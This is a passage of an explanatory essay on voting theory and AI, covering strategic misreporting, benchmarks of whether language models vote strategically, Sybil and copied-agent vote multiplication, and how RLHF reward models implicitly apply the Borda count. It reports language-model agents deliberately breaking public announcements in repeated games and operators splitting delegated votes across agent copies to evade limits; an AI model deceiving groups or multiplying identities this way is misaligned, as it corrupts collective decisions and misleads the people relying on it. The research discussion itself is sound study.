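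Three members rank the candidates A-B-C, two A-C-B, two B-C-A and four C-B-A. If everyone votes honestly under plurality, A wins with five votes to C's four and B's two. The two B-C-A voters can see that B has no chance, and they prefer C to A. If both vote for C, C wins 6–5, and they get their second choice instead of their last.

Under Borda, honest ballots elect C, the last choice of the three A-B-C voters, with 12 points to B's 11 and A's 10. If two of those voters give up on A, who wasn't going to win anyway, and report B-A-C, B gains two points and wins with 13 to C's 12.

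The B-C-A voters would also like B to win under Borda. They already rank B first, so all they can do is push C down. If both report B-A-C, C falls to 10 points, but A rises to 12 and beats B's 11, so the two voters elect their last choice. If only one of them had done this, all three candidates would have tied on 11. Whether a false ballot helps depends on how everyone else votes, including allies who might misreport in the same way.

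Voters can also manipulate rules that always elect the Condorcet winner by creating a cycle. If both B-C-A voters report B-A-C, A beats C 7–4, C beats B 6–5 and B beats A 6–5. Minimax, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is narrowest, then ties A and B. The two voters have given up C, their second choice, for an even chance of B, their first, or A, their last.

Under instant runoff, nobody in the department can gain by misreporting. The four C-B-A voters already get their favourite, so they have no reason to change. However the other seven vote, either A or B will have at most three first places, so C will reach the final round. C will then win, because six of the eleven voters prefer C to A, six prefer C to B, and none of them would help elect the candidate they like less.

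Instant runoff can still reward misreporting. In Burlington, 1,513 voters ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss last. If 372 of them had put Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated instead of Montroll, and Montroll would then have beaten Kiss.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that changing the rule can't remove the problem. Their theorem covers every voting rule that meets four conditions:

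- It picks exactly one winner from the voters' rankings, without using chance.
- It accepts any ranking from any voter.
- At least three options can win.
- No voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

For every such rule, there is at least one profile in which a single voter gets a better result by misreporting. The department's plurality vote contains an example. Two voters switched, but only one of the switches changes the winner. The first switch leaves A and C tied 5–5, so it changes the winner if the group breaks ties in favour of C. If ties go to A, the second switch does.

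The proof is short for two voters, Ann and Ben, and three options. Suppose voting honestly is always best for both. Once Ann's ballot is fixed, Ben's menu is the set of options he could get elected by changing his own ballot. Since honesty is best for Ben, his favorite option on the menu must always win.

1. Ann's favourite is always on Ben's menu. Some pair of ballots elects it, so if Ben casts his ballot from that pair, Ann can get her favourite by casting hers. Honesty must do at least as well for her. It follows that if both put the same option first, it wins.
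2. The menu depends only on Ann's favourite. Suppose Ann's favourite is A, and C is on the menu after one of her two possible ballots but not after the other. If Ben ranks the options C-A-B, the first ballot elects C and the second elects A. Ann would then gain by casting the second when her true ranking was the first.
3. The menu can't contain exactly two options. Suppose it contains only A and B when Ann's favourite is A. If Ann ranks A-C-B and Ben ranks C-B-A, B wins. Ann prefers C to B, and could elect C by putting it first, as Ben does.
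4. The menu therefore contains either Ann's favourite alone or all three options, and it must be the same kind for each favourite. Suppose putting A first left only A on the menu, while putting B first left everything on it. If Ann ranked B-A-C and Ben put C first, C would win, and Ann would gain by putting A first.

If only Ann's favourite is ever on the menu, Ann is a dictator. If everything always is, Ben is.

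Dropping a condition can make it safe to vote honestly. With two options, majority rule gives no one a reason to lie. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) points out that the same is true of electing the median voter's favourite when preferences are single-peaked. The random-ballot lottery from the previous section also makes it safe to vote honestly, but it picks the winner by chance.

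Approval and rating ballots have the same problem. Gibbard proved a broader result that applies to any kind of ballot. If a voting rule has three or more possible winners, no dictator and no use of chance, a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on how others vote. For example, an approval voter may need to know how others will vote to decide whether to mark a second choice.

The theorem guarantees that a rule has at least one profile where a voter gains by misreporting, but it doesn't show how many such profiles there are or whether a voter could recognise one. One ballot almost never changes the result of an election with thousands of voters, but a single strategic voter matters much more on a committee.

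### Could the calculation be too hard?

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a rule might be safe in practice if finding a useful false ballot took too much computation. For many rules, finding one takes very little computation. Under Borda, a voter who knows the other ballots and wants to elect X can put X first and then rank the rivals from fewest points on those ballots to most. This elects X if any ballot the voter could cast would do so.

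But for one unusual rule based on head-to-head votes, they proved that the problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case of it quickly would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote, whose single-winner form is instant runoff. Borda's simple recipe doesn't work there, because moving one option up a ballot can change which option drops out first, which changes where those votes go next, and so on through the count.

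This protection depends on having many options, because with only five, a computer can try all 120 possible rankings. NP-hardness also describes the hardest cases, which may be rare. Toby Walsh tested the single transferable vote on random and real ballots, and in almost every election a computer could easily find a successful false ballot for one voter or prove that none existed.

Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz gave a more general reason for doubt. They considered voters with random rankings, and rules that aren't close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options. As voters and options are added, the share of sets of rankings in which somebody can gain by lying may fall, but only at a moderate rate (no faster than one over a fixed power of their numbers). So a voter who tries false ballots at random will succeed a meaningful share of the time. Real rankings aren't random, so this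 doesn't give the rate for actual elections.

Complexity may still discourage people from voting strategically. In one laboratory experiment, it made successful strategic voting less common, but instead of voting honestly, voters tended to swap their first and second choices, a rule of thumb that doesn't necessarily help them.

### What neural networks learned

Voters can't usually be expected to know everyone else's ballot, so Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how much a voter could gain by misreporting with less information. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, on elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's preferences and limited information about the others, such as the number of first places for each candidate or the winner of each head-to-head vote.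 It then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers measured how much better the voter did, on average, with that ranking than with an honest one.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy to manipulate |
| Borda | Very easy to manipulate, even for small networks |
| Black's (the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner) | Shares Borda's weakness |
| Instant runoff | Resistant when information is limited |
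| Minimax | Among the two most resistant |
| Split Cycle | Among the two most resistant |
| Nanson (repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda scores) | Manipulable in two of three kinds of election |
| Stable Voting (chooses among Split Cycle's winners if there are several) | Barely manipulable with 11 voters, more so with 10 |

Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, yet networks learned to gain by misreporting votes under it. They failed only when the researchers placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map and had each voter prefer closer candidates. In those elections, even the best networks couldn't gain under Nanson, Minimax or Split Cycle. Such elections usually have a Condorcet winner, and chances to create a useful cycle seem rare.

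In the other two kinds of election, large networks given only the results of the head-to-head votes, without the margins, could gain somewhat by misreporting under all eight rules. First-place totals were much less useful. With six candidates, they helped under plurality but hardly at all under the other rules.

Instant runoff resisted manipulation because the networks lacked information, so its resistance may not last. A voter with full information can gain more from lying under instant runoff than under some of the other rules. Just knowing who would win an honest vote let the networks capture 30–40% of the possible gain under instant runoff. The same information gained them almost nothing under Minimax or Split Cycle, and sometimes led them to do worse than an honest voter. A committee that expects its members to learn about one another's ballots therefore has some reason to prefer those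 two rules.

All of this applies to one strategic voter among honest ones. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when several voters act together or everyone votes strategically.

### Do language models vote strategically?

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a test of whether language models can find strategic votes. It has 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, Borda, approval, instant runoff and a head-to-head rule. In exactly half of them, the model's voter can gain by lying. The model sees the other four ballots, and its instructions tell it to vote honestly, tell it to get the best result it can, remind it that honesty matters, or cast it as an expert in voting theory. (Instructions can also change an agent's influence in a discussion, which a later section covers.)

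The paper reports no results for language models, and none seem to have appeared since. In the paper's elections where a voter can gain by misreporting, a random ballot improves the result for that voter 22% of the time. The rate is 30% under instant runoff and 13% under Borda. Instant runoff is therefore the easiest rule to manipulate by luck in these tiny elections, although it is the hardest to manipulate in theory.

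The researchers produced the benchmark's answer key with a program that tries every ballot and records the best outcome. In a small committee, an AI agent that can write and run code can do the same if it knows the other ballots. It remains uncertain how often agents will have that information and whether they will choose to use it.

The closest evidence on that choice comes from matching, in which a central procedure assigns people to places, such as pupils to schools, based on the rankings they report. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that under two such procedures, language-model agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had. Only one of the two guarantees that no one can gain by lying. A third procedure, which has the same guarantee, didn't always produce more truthful reports than the one without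 it. So the agents' honesty can't have come entirely from working out that lying wouldn't help them.

Such honesty may not carry over to votes. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie*, agents publicly announced what they would do and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were deliberate, meaning the agent's private plan already contained the different action. Anyone who wants honest AI voters will have to test them under the voting rule and stakes they will actually face.

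### Misleading one's own representative

Even an honest AI representative can only report what its owner has told it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, modelled two people who decide how much to tell their representatives. Suppose Alice and Bob are planning a weekend, and plans are rated from 0 (outgoing) to 100 (quiet). Alice's ideal is 80, Bob's is 30, and the AI initially assumes everyone's ideal is 50. Each representative reports a weighted average of 50 and its owner's true ideal. The more the owner reveals, the more weight the true ideal gets, but revealing more takes more effort. The final plan is the average of the two reports.

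If neither reveals anything, the plan is 50. If Alice reveals enough to put half the weight on her true ideal, her representative reports 65 and the plan moves to 57.5. That is further from what Bob wants, so he has more reason to reveal something too. If Bob's ideal were 70 instead, Alice's effort would help him, and he could avoid the effort of revealing anything himself. Chen and colleagues found that, in general, people who disagree compete to reveal more, while people who agree tend to rely on each other.

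People in this model can stay silent but can't lie. If they could lie, averaging would give them a reason to exaggerate. When both representatives know their owners' true ideals, the plan is 55, but if Alice claimed her ideal was 100, it would be 65. With three or more people, the group could adopt the median report instead, and no one would gain by exaggerating if everyone prefers plans closer to their ideal.

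Letting the representatives vote strategically so that their owners don't have to would not help either. The representatives and the official rule together turn the owners' statements into a winner, so the combination is itself a voting rule. If that combined rule meets the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, some owner will sometimes gain by misleading their own representative.

### When one voter casts many ballots

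May's anonymity condition requires a voting rule to treat all ballots equally, which is fair to people only if each person casts one. Under plurality in the department, one C-B-A voter who cast three ballots instead of one would make C the winner, 6–5. People can do this online by opening extra accounts, and someone who runs an AI agent can do it by copying the agent. The copies add no new person whose wishes the group should count, and on a question of fact they add little or no new evidence.

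A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter can benefit from casting extra ballots. This is harder to achieve than giving voters no reason to lie. Under majority rule between two options, for example, no voter gains by misreporting their preference, but a voter can gain by voting twice.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies all the voting rules, including those that use chance, that are false-name-proof, treat all options equally and never make a voter better off by not voting. The most responsive of these rules draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, it wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides between them. Every other qualifying rule mixes this one with choosing an option at random. In the department, the voters don't all agree on the order of any two candidates, so A, B and C would each win a third of the time.

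The case of two options shows why the rule has to ignore the totals. If A and B have one vote each, equal treatment gives each a 50% chance. A second vote for A can't raise A's chance, because then A's supporter would gain by voting twice. It can't lower A's chance either, because then a real second supporter would do better by not voting. So A's chance is still 50% at 2–1, and by the same argument at 3–1 and at 100–1.

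Designing a rule that voters can't exploit isn't much easier when they can cheat only in the simplest way, by submitting the same ballot repeatedly. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) considered rules that don't use chance in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*. If nobody can gain by repeating a ballot or by staying at home, a repeated ballot must leave the winner unchanged. The winner can then depend only on which rankings appear, not on how many voters submitted each one. Suppose every possible ranking appears once. Swapping the names of any two options leaves this set of ballots the same, so a rule that treats the options equally cannot pick a winner.

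Some rules prevent voters from gaining by multiplying their votes because they treat the options unequally. For example, a group that votes separately on each item in a list can adopt an item only if everyone supports it, or adopt it if anyone does. Under either rule, copies of a supporter have no effect. Requiring unanimity could suit a team of AI agents that decides whether to approve a dangerous action, because an attacker couldn't outvote a single agent that objects, but it would also let a single false identity block every action.

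### Making extra votes expensive

The results for false-name-proof rules are so discouraging partly because they assume that extra votes cost nothing. Wagman and Conitzer gave each extra vote a cost, c, measured as a fraction of what the voter gains if their side wins. For two options that each have at least one vote, the best false-name-proof rule elects the leader with probability ½ + c × its lead in votes, up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises a side's chance of winning by at most c, so the voter's expected gain from casting it never exceeds its cost.

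If c is 0.15, an option that leads by one vote wins 65% of the time, one that leads by two wins 80% of the time, and one that leads by four always wins. As the number of independent voters grows, leads this small become rare, and the rule almost always elects the majority's choice.

The cost c is measured relative to what winning is worth to the voter. If a false identity costs $1 and winning is worth $1,000, c is 0.001, and a lead must reach 500 votes to be safe. Running another copy of an agent may cost less than $1, so the group would have to charge for something harder to copy, such as verified identity.

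Voters can also share the cost of extra votes. Suppose the count is 2–2 and an extra vote costs c = 0.15. One extra vote for A raises A's chances by 15 percentage points, which benefits both of A's supporters, so together they gain twice what they pay. To prevent this, the rule must give each added vote less weight as a side's support grows. This lowers the leader's chance of winning at 5–2 from 95% to 66%. If c is 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of a large electorate prefer A, a rule that resists such coalitions elects the minority's choice at least 40% of the time.

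Requiring more credits for each additional vote can increase the gain from having several identities. Quadratic voting does this to let people show how much they care: a person spends one credit for one vote, four for two and 100 for ten. Someone with ten identities can cast one vote from each, and so get ten votes for ten credits instead of 100.

### Assuming that some voters are fake

Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon instead accepted that some false or duplicate identities, known as Sybils, will get through, and asked how a group can still make decisions if it can limit their share. Their rules protect the status quo, so that Sybils can't change it against the will of the genuine voters.

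Suppose a group knows that at most ten of 100 ballots are false. A proposal with 55 votes might have only 45 genuine supporters out of 90, which isn't a majority. With 56 votes it must have at least 46, so the group can safely require 56.

This protection makes it harder for genuine voters to change anything. If all ten Sybils vote no, a proposal needs 56 of the 90 genuine voters, or 62%. The required support rises quickly with the number of Sybils, and once they cast a third of the ballots, they can block a change that every genuine voter wants. The method therefore can't replace an identity check, but it can cope with a few copied agents that slip past one.

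### Many votes in one agent's hands

An agent can also gain many votes without deception if people delegate their votes to it. Under liquid democracy, voters can either vote themselves or delegate their vote to someone else, who can delegate it again. This is meant to let people who know little about a question rely on those who know more. Delegations can form a circle in which nobody votes, but the greater danger is that too many chains of delegation end with the same voter.

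When a vote has a correct answer, delegation can harm the group even if everyone chooses their delegate sensibly. In an example from *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), a majority vote is right with probability 0.997. If everyone delegates to the most competent voter, the probability falls to 0.731 because the others no longer correct that voter's mistakes.

People may tend to delegate too much. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, describe two experiments in which participants delegated two to three times as often as the theory predicted, and liquid democracy did worse than ordinary majority voting both times. But other work they review suggests that delegation will usually do no harm if people tend to delegate to those who are better informed.

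Voting power is already concentrated in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members usually vote with digital tokens they own. In one study, turnout averaged 6.3%, and the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of the voting power. In two large DAOs, three to five voters could decide most votes. AI agents might help by making it easier for small holders to vote, but Xia and colleagues warn that agents could also make the concentration worse, since one capable agent could collect delegations from many people. Nobody seems to have measured this effect yet.

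An operator could get around a limit on how many votes one agent may hold by dividing the delegations among several copies of the agent, each under its own name. According to Xia and colleagues, no current standard for identifying agents on a blockchain is guaranteed to prevent this. Even a strict limit on each agent would leave the operator in control of all those votes unless the group also knew who ran the agents.

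## Does training a model on many people's preferences apply a voting rule?

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Training combines these judgments into a single model, much as a voting rule combines ballots into one result, so a group can make a collective decision without knowing that it has voted. Under some conditions, the rule that training applies is the Borda count.

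### From comparisons to rewards

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Raters see a prompt with two possible answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single number, its reward.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

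The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also the basis of Elo ratings in chess:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and exp(x) is e to the power x. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split, and if A's reward is one point higher, it predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. The developer looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula.

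The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality, so it cannot represent that some raters like short answers and others like long ones.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if raters disagree, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count. Raters don't need to submit full rankings, because adding up the votes from separate pairs gives the same totals, as Borda showed.

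The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, the shares of raters that the formula predicts will prefer an answer to each of its rivals must add up to the same total as the actual shares. If the totals differed, raising or lowering that answer's reward would improve the fit. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher actual total. The actual total is the answer's Borda score, so answers with higher Borda scores must get higher rewards.

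*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red-green-blue and three rank them blue-red-green. Red beats green 5–0 and loses to blue 3–2, so it scores 5 + 2 = 7. Blue beats both other colours 3–2 and scores 6, and green scores 2. Red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people put blue first.

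If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. They make these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

Red's actual shares against blue and green add up to 140%, and so do its predicted shares. But the formula predicts that red beats blue, when blue actually beats red. This happens because the formula has only one number for each colour, and red's unanimous win over green raises red's number.

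Blue has 60% of the first places, less than the two thirds that guarantee a win under Borda with three options. Whether red should win is the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet. There is a case for red, because it is nobody's last choice while blue is the last choice of two people. Siding with Borda by accident, through a formula chosen for other reasons, seems harder to defend.

Training also inherits Borda's weakness to strategic votes. If the three blue supporters claimed to prefer green to red, red's score would fall to 4 and green's would rise to 5, so blue would win with 6. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) consider this less pressing when there are very many possible answers and the aim is to score them all rather than pick one winner. That seems right for an isolated rater, but less so for an organised group that cares about one topic.

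### Which comparisons, and what kind of disagreement?

The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can assign any reward to any answer.

The first assumption matters even with three colours. If raters see each pair that includes green half as often as red against blue, red and blue get equal rewards. If they see those pairs even less often, blue comes out ahead. So whoever selects the pairs can change the winner without changing anyone's preferences, much as a chair can by setting the agenda. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that an answer's reward depends on which other answers are in the training data, because the reward in effect compares it with them. Raters also have unequal weight, since someone who judges a thousand pairs has a hundred times as many votes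 as someone who judges ten.

Whether the method is suitable also depends on why raters disagree. Suppose every answer has a true value and raters misjudge it at random, with errors that follow the same pattern for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted rewards then usually put the answers in the right order. The method therefore suits questions with a correct answer, provided that raters don't share a bias. It is harder to justify when raters want different things, because then the answers have no single true value.

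The researchers give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Suppose 80% of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The other 20% need this information badly. An answer that leaves it out wins the comparison 80–20, even if including it would do more good overall. With two answers, every familiar voting rule follows the majority, so this result isn't specific to Borda. They also proved that no method that learns only from comparisons can always identify the answer with the highest average value, because a comparison doesn't show how much a rater cares.

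They then tested what merging different standards does to a real dataset. In half of its comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
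|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores and caution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, and judges the answer by the bottom of that range. An answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide range, so it scores low. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. When answers were judged by their average score, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the standard method. Many kinds of averaging could produce that 25.1%, so this isn't a direct test of the Borda result, but it does show that disagreement in the data can contain useful information that a single reward leaves out.

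### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing Borda with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras described in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. A lottery gives each option a probability of winning. One lottery beats another if, when an option is drawn from each, more voters on average prefer the first lottery's option than prefer the second's. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it.

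In the colour example, the maximal lottery always picks blue. Blue beats red and green by one vote each, so any lottery that sometimes picks red or green loses to blue on average. The same argument works for every Condorcet winner. On Malkevitch's 55 ballots, for example, the maximal lottery would always pick E.

In a majority cycle, every option loses to another, so the lottery has to choose among them at random. If three people rank the colours red-green-blue, green-blue-red and blue-red-green, each colour wins with probability 1/3. When the margins differ, each of the three options gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 39-ballot cycle from the first section, A beat B by 11 votes, B beat C by 15 and C beat A by 13. A therefore wins with probability 15/39, B with 13/39 and C with 11/39.

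A language model usually draws its answers from a probability distribution, so choosing at random may seem less odd for a model than it would for electing a mayor. If people's preferences about tone or style form a cycle, it seems reasonable for a model to vary its style, though varying its answer to a factual question would be much harder to defend.

Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, turns out to aim for the same lottery. The developer trains a preference model instead of a reward model. It takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle, which a single scale of rewards can't. The developer then trains the language model so that people would prefer its answers at least half the time on average, whatever rival model it is compared with. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two language models,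 in which neither would be preferred more often if it changed how it answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this equilibrium is the maximal lottery, as long as people who are indifferent choose at random.

In practice, developers would use a slightly different version that, like standard training, penalizes moving away from the original model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty guarantees a unique equilibrium. But the penalty also pulls the result away from the exact maximal lottery and towards whatever the original model tended to produce.

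To compare the methods, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour. Each set of training data had 2,048 comparisons from an invented population. When the population was the five people above, standard training produced a model that almost always answered red, while a method from the Nash learning family produced one that almost always answered blue. When green was removed, both models answered blue. When the preferences formed the three-way cycle, the model with standard training answered green, apparently by chance, and the other model gave each colour about a third of the time.

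The results match the theory, but the test was easy. The answers were single words, and the Nash-style method took the preference shares directly from the data instead of learning a preference model that works on new answers.

Despite the name, a maximal lottery may also give a minority no chance of getting the answer it prefers. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the lottery always picks the first. Munos and colleagues argue that their method reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a reward model does, and this is true in their example, where the preferences form a cycle. But when there is a Condorcet winner, their method gives everyone that answer.

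### Can a reward model overrule a unanimous preference?

If everyone prefers A to B, A has the higher Borda score. A reward model that could give any answer any reward would therefore respect unanimous preferences, as Arrow's Pareto condition requires. Real reward models are less flexible because they have to score new answers by the features they share with old ones.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Training picks the weights that minimise a loss, a penalty for predictions that don't match the raters' choices. They proved that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate the Pareto condition, which they call Pareto optimality. It can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires training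 to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if some choice of weights gives that ranking.

Both can fail even if every voter gives a complete ranking, so collecting more comparisons of the same answers would not solve the problem.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this can happen with just one rater and three answers. Suppose the rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1, while the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. The best fit then has weights of about 1 and 0.004:

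| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Rater's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The rater prefers C to B, but B gets the higher reward. A differs greatly from the other two on the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight there lets the model predict both of A's wins with high confidence. B and C are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the training loss. Training doesn't usually set a fixed limit on the weights, but disagreement between raters also keeps them small, because a confident prediction greatly increases the loss whenever a rater chooses the other answer.

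More complex reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They conjecture that the same holds for larger networks, including the transformers that developers use. Their counterexample needs more answers as the degree rises, so a failure is at least harder to construct for a more flexible model. Neither paper measured how often trained reward models overrule a unanimous preference.

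There are two possible repairs. The first, from Ge and colleagues, replaces the loss with a voting rule based on Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat head-to-head. Their version considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that place one answer above another whenever everyone prefers it. It puts the answer with the highest Copeland score first if any such ranking allows it, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. This meets both conditions, but the developer needs to know which answer the majority prefers in every pair.

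Hollender and Kraiczy kept the usual training and changed the data. They proved that weighted-sum rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons evenly cover every direction of difference between answers and the differences are all the same size. The guarantee also covers answers that nobody has compared. Real datasets won't meet these requirements exactly, but developers could rescale the differences, give rare kinds of comparison more weight or collect more of them.

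Majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data, but it isn't clear that this is a loss. If 51% of voters have one set of priorities and 49% have another, majority consistency requires the reward model to adopt the first set entirely, even though many people would prefer a compromise.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes every loss function as an implicit voting rule, so a developer who chooses a loss is also choosing how to combine people's preferences. Researchers have designed losses that approximate Copeland's rule and other rules based on head-to-head votes. The survey's 18 open problems include how to prove that a trained system meets a given condition, how to keep it meeting that condition when the population changes, and who should choose the conditions.

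### How far does the comparison with elections go?

Elections have a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce endless answers. Dai and Fleisig point out that raters see only a few of these and the reward model has to score the rest, which is like using ballots to rank candidates who weren't on them. With so many possible answers, no single one is likely to beat all the others.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that there is always a Smith set, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside it in a majority vote. There may be no best summary of the French Revolution, but there could be a group of good ones, each of which a majority prefers to any summary outside the group, and any of those would do. This works only if the group is small. The McKelvey–Schofield theorem gives some reason to doubt that it is, because if chains of majority votes link almost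 all the options, the Smith set includes nearly every summary, good or bad.

Another objection is that nobody chose the raters to represent the model's users. They are people a developer has hired or collected feedback from. Mishra (2023) reported in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that about half of OpenAI's raters were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, probably because labour there is cheap, and that the company selected raters who agreed with its researchers. No voting rule can account for the views of people who were never asked. The Borda result still describes how training combines the raters' preferences, but those preferences may differ from the public's.

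Mishra also argues from the theorems of Arrow and Sen that no democratic procedure could align one model with everybody. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out choosing a reasonable rule and accepting its faults, as countries do when they hold elections. Sen's theorem supports the argument better, because it shows that a group can't always respect both unanimous preferences and each person's right to decide their own private matters. A single model will therefore sometimes override what a user should be free to decide. For these reasons, Mishra favours models for particular groups of users. That would avoid some of the conflicts, just as people who can order their own meals don't need to vote on dinner. Separate models wouldn't settle what a model should refuse to do for anyone, because those refusals also protect other people.

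Mishra also makes the more modest proposal that developers should publish the voting rule they use. To make this informative, they would have to disclose the loss, how they selected the pairs, who the raters were and how many comparisons each made, because all of these affect the result.

Developers also train models with written principles. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its answers according to a list of principles, which replace many human judgments about harm. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter that prefers whichever answer follows it better. They think the Pareto condition matters more here than with human raters, because three principles will often all favour the same answer, while a large crowd of raters rarely will. Under that condition, an answer that is more helpful, more honest and less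 harmful than another should get the higher reward.

The case for treating voters equally doesn't carry over to principles, even though the mathematics may be the same. People have a claim to an equal say, whereas a principle against helping to build weapons should count for more than one about politeness, so somebody has to set the weights. In the dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the developer collected the comparisons in a way that gave each standard half of them, and no rater voted on that split. An and Du point out that a list of principles raises its own questions of social choice, such as whose principles to include and which should prevail when they conflict.

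## When AI agents vote on a question of fact, what makes the result reliable?

An AI committee voting on a question of fact is worth running only if it is right more often than a single agent. Condorcet's jury theorem gives the classic reason to expect it will be.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of voters, N, choose between two answers, and each independently has the same probability, p, of being right. The majority is right with probability

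P = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N.

For three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. Larger committees do better:

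| Voters | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% | Each right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 98% |
| 21 | 17% | 83% | over 99% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | over 99% |

Adding voters two at a time raises the majority's accuracy towards certainty if p, each voter's chance of being right, is above one half, and lowers it towards zero if p is below one half. Accuracy falls in the second case because voters usually choose the wrong answer, and a larger group's majority is more likely to choose whatever its members usually choose.

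With more than two possible answers, plurality voting can succeed even if each voter is usually wrong. If voters pick the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a very large committee will almost certainly choose the right one. But if 40% still pick the right answer and 45% pick the same wrong answer, that wrong answer will almost certainly win.

### When voters make the same mistakes

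The theorem assumes that one voter's mistake doesn't make another voter's mistake more or less likely. Suppose three independent agents are each right 60% of the time, and the operator adds two copies of one of them. That agent and its copies now cast three of the five votes, so its answer always wins, and the committee's accuracy falls from 64.8% to 60%.

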